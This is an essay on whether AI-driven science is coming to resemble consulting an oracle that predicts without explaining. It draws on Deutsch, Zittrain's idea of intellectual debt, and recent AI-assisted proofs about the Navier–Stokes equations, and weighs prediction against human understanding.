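Someone could reasonably think that scientists lose little by not understanding such a model. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a common empiricist view on which explanations contribute to knowledge only by helping people get the observations right, and the model would already do that. Most people already rely on things they don't understand. Patients cured by an antibiotic, for example, rarely know how it kills bacteria. Insisting on understanding could also do harm. Shalyt and colleagues consider that AI systems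 might make discoveries using new mathematics that they cannot explain to people, in which case trying to understand the discoveries might slow progress. If this delayed a cure for cancer, people would die who could have been treated.

However, many people want to know why things happen, not only to benefit from accurate predictions. A perfect table of eclipses would give their dates without explaining what causes them. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* argues that accurate predictions might satisfy an engineer, but that human understanding must remain a core goal of basic science.

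*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) warns that scientists could not debate theories they could not understand, extend them, or know when the theories fail. A perfect machine would remove the worry about failure, but people would still be unable to debate the theories. They might also lose some control over their aims, because people can ask only for things they can conceive of. Nobody asked for radio, for example, before Maxwell's theory implied that radio waves could exist. The machine could suggest new aims, but people who did not understand the suggestions would have to rely on it to decide which aims were worth pursuing.

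## How close present science is to consulting an oracle

In *The Theory of Everything*, the first chapter of *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), the physicist David Deutsch imagines that an extraterrestrial scientist leaves us an oracle that can perfectly predict the outcome of any possible experiment but never explains one. Deutsch thinks we would need scientific theories as much as before. If theories were only tools for prediction, as instrumentalists believe, the oracle would leave us no use for them except as entertainment.

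An engineer designing a spaceship could describe the design and a test flight to the oracle, which would predict how the flight went. But she would have to think of the design herself, and if the oracle predicted an explosion on takeoff, she could not work out how to prevent it without understanding how the ship was supposed to work. Similarly, scientists could use the oracle to test a theory only after they had thought of the theory and a suitable experiment. Deutsch concludes that the oracle would replace experiments but not theories. He adds that the physical world is already such an oracle, since it gives the result of any experiment we manage to set up but provides no explanations.

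Scientists also use explanations to decide what is worth testing. Deutsch's example is the claim that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. Nobody bothers to test it, because it doesn't explain how the cure would work and there are infinitely many claims like it. An oracle would make each claim easy to test, but someone would still have to choose which ones to test.

### When a machine asks the questions

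Deutsch assumed that people would question the oracle, but a program could do it by proposing a design, getting the oracle's prediction, changing the design slightly and keeping whatever works better. Whether this succeeds depends on the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a spaceship has 100 parts and each comes in 10 versions, which makes 10¹⁰⁰ designs. If the program can improve each part separately, it needs only about 1,000 questions. But if the ship explodes unless 20 of the parts are all right, the oracle predicts only an explosion until then, and the program can't tell which changes help. It would have to find one combination in 10²⁰, which could take 3,000 years at a billion questions a second. An engineer who understood why the ship exploded could rule out most of the combinations at once.

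Programs that search in this way already exist. Google's system for forecasting COVID-19 admissions did, using past data as the oracle. Deutsch could answer that a program good at guessing what to try must have learned something that works like an explanation. That may be true, but his argument would then support only a weaker conclusion, that someone or something needs explanations to use an oracle, and this could be a machine whose explanations no person can read.

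People still choose most of the problems. Emmanuel Jeannot worries in *The Industrialization of Research* that too few people will do the choosing. His main example is the Genesis Mission, a US government program that aims to double scientific productivity within ten years with the help of AI agents. Its priorities include energy, materials and biotechnology but not climate science. Jeannot points out that nobody planned the discovery of penicillin or of the faint radiation left over from the early universe. This danger comes from the people who fund and direct the machines, and it would exist even if every machine's answers came with a perfect explanation.

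### Features of an oracle

A full oracle would answer questions of every kind, always correctly and without reasons. People would have no independent way to check its answers, and they would depend on it because nothing could replace it. The table gives a rough judgment of how closely two kinds of predictor resemble such an oracle in each respect.

| Feature | Protein structure prediction | Learned weather forecasts |
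|---|---|---|
| Breadth of questions | Low: the shapes of proteins and of molecules attached to them | Low: the atmosphere over the coming days and weeks |
| Reliability | Medium: good for natural proteins with many known relatives, worse for second shapes and mutations | Medium: better than physics-based forecasts on most measures, doubtful for storms unlike any in the training data |
| Absence of reasons | High: users get a shape and a confidence score | Medium: nobody can follow the calculation, but meteorologists can interpret the resulting maps |
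| Difficulty of checking | Medium: measuring one shape can take months or years | Low: the weather arrives within days |
| Dependence | Medium: the alternative is slow measurement | Low: weather services still run physics-based models |

Deutsch accepted that people might be almost as satisfied with an oracle's weather forecasts as with a theory, but only if the forecasts were complete and perfect. Since real forecasts are neither, he wanted to know the forecasters' reasons. He would take more precautions against tomorrow's wind if it came from a distant hurricane than from a nearby area of high pressure. A learned model's output doesn't include reasons, but it covers pressure and wind over the whole globe, so a meteorologist can see on the map whether there is a hurricane. Such detailed output makes a predictor more useful than a bare oracle, provided its users have a theory for interpreting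 it.

It is hard to establish that an oracle is reliable when nobody can check its answers, because people learn that a source is reliable by checking some of them. If they checked 1,000 answers at random and all were correct, they could be 95 percent confident that the error rate for such questions was below about 0.3 percent, since $0.997^{1000}$ is about 0.05. They still wouldn't know the error rate for a different kind of question, just as the barometer rule's record on the coast did not show how often it would fail in the mountains. Anyone who trusts an oracle on questions that nobody can check has to assume that those questions resemble the ones people did check.

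### Intellectual debt

When people use answers now and leave the reasons for later, they take on what the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls "intellectual debt". In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain (2022) compares the practice to taking out a loan, which people may repay quickly, after a century or never. For instance, the mechanism of the wakefulness drug modafinil is unknown, according to its leaflet. Zittrain thinks such loans are often worth taking, and that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked.

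When a system's predictions come without an explanation, people cannot foresee how it will respond to unusual cases. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked the same to a person, and Google's image recognizer classified it as guacamole. Companies may also be content with answers alone and keep them private, so the academics who would look for a theory behind them never learn what needs explaining.

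These debts compound when one system's output becomes another's input. Zittrain's example is an ordinary used book about flies that was listed on Amazon for $1.7 million in 2011. Each day, one seller set its price at 99.83 percent of a rival's, and the rival set its own at 127.059 percent of the first seller's. Together, the two rules raised the price by about 27 percent a day, which would take a $50 book past $1.7 million in 44 days. Each rule made sense for the seller who used it, and a biologist worked out both from a few days of prices. He probably could not have done so if the sellers had used opaque models.

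Errors also accumulate along a chain of models. Suppose one model predicts a protein's shape, a second uses the shape to predict which drugs will bind to it, and a third uses that result to predict side effects. If each is right, say, 90 percent of the time and any mistake spoils the final answer, the chain is right only 73 percent of the time. Someone who finds a wrong answer at the end has no reasoning to trace back to the faulty model, so she has to test each stage separately.

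Adding another model as a checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. If a model is wrong in 10 percent of cases and an independent checker catches nine errors out of ten, 1 percent of the answers are wrong without anyone noticing. If the checker cannot detect half of the errors because it learned from the same data, and catches nine out of ten of the rest, 5.5 percent are. Jeannot expects this problem in automated research, where the same underlying models may propose a hypothesis, design the experiment and analyze the results. Later models may then learn from the mistakes that are published. Similarly, many weather forecasting networks reproduced the overly weak cyclones in the ERA5 reanalysis. Meteorologists noticed because they had separate records of the storms.

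Zittrain proposes a public "balance sheet" that would show where society relies on unexplained answers. Companies would deposit copies of widely used data and algorithms with academic institutions, and researchers could then look for explanations first where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Proofs that people have yet to digest

Mathematics found by AI might seem free of intellectual debt, because a proof consists of reasons. The most famous case concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For a fluid with a constant density of 1, they are

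$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

where $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ the pressure, $\nu$ the viscosity and $f$ an outside force. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026 AI agents at OpenAI proved that it can.

Any flow with $\nabla\cdot u = 0$ satisfies the equations if the outside force $f$ makes up the difference between the other terms. It is hard to find a flow whose speed grows without limit while $f$ stays smooth. In the solution that OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes, a vortex spirals inward and stretches, and the terms for its motion become enormous but nearly cancel. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already built flows with infinite speeds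 by combining infinitely many layers, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. But the outside force in their examples was not smooth enough for the prize problem.

About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take one person some 700 years to read without a break. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. But people had chosen the problems, and when the agents solved a related one about frictionless fluids, OpenAI's researchers moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and passed useful ideas between groups.

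A check in Lean establishes that a statement is true, but people still have to make sure it is the statement they meant. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, most experts think of the Navier–Stokes problem without an outside force, so some might regard the September proof as using a loophole. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University made heavy use of AI to prove that infinite speeds can occur without one. People had to understand the subject to see that the problem without a force was a different question and worth asking, which supports Deutsch.

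A computer can also check a proof that nobody understands. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can verify, from an intelligible one, whose ideas mathematicians can grasp and reuse. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) similarly separate a proof's formal correctness from its value in mathematical practice. De Toffoli and Duede think OpenAI produced an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not yet a solution, because it was not clear that mathematicians had gained the understanding they wanted. They warn that an intelligible argument with gaps can hold a field back, so they want proofs of both kinds.

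The lack of understanding matters more here than in a weather forecast. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the answer would have little direct use, because engineers and forecasters already know well what computer simulations of fluids can do. The problem was valuable as a source of further advances, and Tao (2026) feared that a solution produced mainly by AI would spoil it for that purpose.

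Mathematicians can sometimes come to understand such proofs quickly. In August Alpöge and Buckmaster had a computer-checked proof about frictionless fluids acted on by an outside force, but the AI-written explanation was barely readable. About two weeks later Buckmaster could explain the key ideas to Tao over the phone. In Tao's (2026) summary, one keeps adding small, rapid ripples to a flow, and the slower parts of the flow amplify each set of ripples until it takes over. The proof was easier to understand because it extended a method people had invented.

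Other proofs are much further from being understood. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three results from November by how well people understood them. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written a readable proof for frictionless fluids without an outside force. The corresponding proof for Navier–Stokes still needed to be written up properly, but its strategy was clear. Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, from which many precise results about prime numbers follow, existed only as an enormous Lean file generated by an internal AI model, and other mathematicians were trying to extract the proof's strategy.

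Few results will get this much attention if machines produce them by the hundred. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. The model therefore seems to have made no publishable progress on most of the problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors in less than 24 hours. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". If a specialist needed two weeks to understand each manuscript, understanding all 722 would take about 28 years of work.

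### Is science already partly there?

The best argument that present science is close to consulting an oracle begins with ordinary users. A biologist who looks up a little-studied protein in AlphaFold's database gets a predicted shape that is probably right but comes with no explanation, and probably nobody will ever measure the protein's actual shape. For her, the database is much like Deutsch's oracle, except that it answers only one kind of question. Machines now answer many other kinds too, and scientists who use them may think they understand more than they do.

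Jeannot argues that science could come to resemble consulting an oracle much more closely. If AI systems produce theories as well as predictions, a correct theory might rest on concepts that no person chose or could follow. People might then need AI to explain theories as well as to find them. He compares this to chess, where grandmasters cannot always explain an engine's move but trust it because the engine wins. Zittrain describes a related suggestion by the philosopher David Weinberger that some natural phenomena may be predictable but too complicated for any simple theory, in which case any intellectual debt about them would be permanent.

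Jeannot gives no example of a correct theory that people cannot understand, and the chess comparison is less discouraging because grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's concepts. But an inaccessible theory would be hard to recognize, since failing to understand something for ten years does not prove that nobody ever will.

The best case that science is not in the oracle scenario rests on this difference between reasons people cannot comprehend and reasons they have not yet worked out. Mathematicians can read a Lean file line by line, however long it is, and some are already looking for the strategy behind Alpöge's proof. Predictors such as AlphaFold give no reasons for their predictions, but they answer a narrow range of questions, and people can test any answer that matters. They also learned from measurements and models that people made with the help of theories.

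For science as a whole, this second case is stronger. The oracle scenario fits some uses of AI, above all predicting the millions of protein shapes that nobody will measure, but scientists still have other ways to find out whether a prediction is right and why.

Jeannot points out that if an AI system can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, universities may decide to train fewer students. That would leave fewer people able to understand a proof or notice a wrong prediction, even if the proofs and predictions were no more opaque than they are now. Weather services could likewise lose the option of going back to their equations if they stopped employing the people who maintain the physics-based models.
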